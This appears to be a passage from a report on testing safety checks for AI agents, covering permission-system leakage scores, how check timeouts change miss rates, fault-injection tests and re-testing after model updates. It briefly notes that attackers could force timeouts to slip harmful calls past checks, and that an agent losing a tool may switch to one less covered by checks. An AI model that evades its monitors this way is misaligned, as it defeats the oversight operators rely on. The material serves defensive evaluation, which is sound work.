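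These scores measure the opportunity a defence leaves for attacks, not how many attacks succeed. AgentDojo's standard attack failed against Sharma and colleagues' agent even without a defence, so they couldn't test whether a tighter defence would have prevented real harm. The benchmark's own code confirms only 27% of the labels, and the rest depend on the rules that generated the calls. Still, if a defence would allow an unneeded payment, a future attack could cause that payment by persuading the agent to propose it.

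The method can also test one part of a defence. Progent narrows its rules as tool results arrive, and this step clearly helps, unlike the injection filter. When Sharma and colleagues froze the rules at the start of the task, leakage rose from 10.3% to 16.1%, while the share of required calls that Progent allowed hardly changed.

### Making a check fail on purpose

A test in which every check answers promptly leaves out an important case. Suppose a check fails to answer on a share q of calls. If the system lets those calls run, and the check otherwise misses a share M of harmful ones, the real miss rate is

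q + (1 − q) × M

If the system blocks unanswered calls instead of letting them run, the same formula gives the false positive rate, with F in place of M. When q is 2%, letting unanswered calls run raises a 7% miss rate to 8.9%, while blocking them raises a 0.4% false positive rate to 2.4%, six times as many wrong blocks. These figures assume that failures are equally likely for harmful and harmless calls. An attacker who could cause timeouts would make q much higher for harmful calls.

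An operator can test how the system handles a failed check by delaying the check's answer past its time limit, stopping the checking service and returning garbled verdicts, each time with both a harmless call and a known harmful one. The operator should record whether the call ran, what the agent did next and whether anyone received an alert. In some tests, tools should also return errors or incomplete data, as they sometimes do in Guardian Agent Bench, because an agent that loses its usual tool may switch to one that the checks cover less well.

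In early runs, Shavit's audit discarded about a quarter of the model's argument conditions without reporting an error, because its parser couldn't handle lists. The final version accepted all 340 conditions, so the published tests never exercised the setting that controls whether the audit allows or flags a call when it can't process a condition.

### Repeating the tests after an update

A new model can change the results even if the defence stays the same. The Decoder reports that in tests by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. An operator who upgraded the model and added a filter in the same week could easily credit the filter with the improvement. Running the new model with the filter off would show how much of the improvement came from the model.

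How well a check works also depends on the model it uses. When Sharma and colleagues replaced Sonnet 5 with the smaller Haiku 4.5 in Permission Assistant, leakage rose from 8.1% to 12.9%, and the share of required calls the assistant allowed fell from 96% to 82%.

Results can change after an update for reasons other than the update. AC4A's leakage was 9.6%, 11.1% and 13.6% in three runs on identical input, because the model wrote different rules each time. An operator should run the old and new versions several times on the same cases, and treat a difference between them as noise if it is no larger than the usual spread between runs of the same version.

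Each test record should include the settings in force and the versions of the model, the agent software and the rules. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 40 coding agents and confirmed 205 security features, 109 of which were off by default. A test with every feature enabled may therefore measure a defence that most users aren't running.
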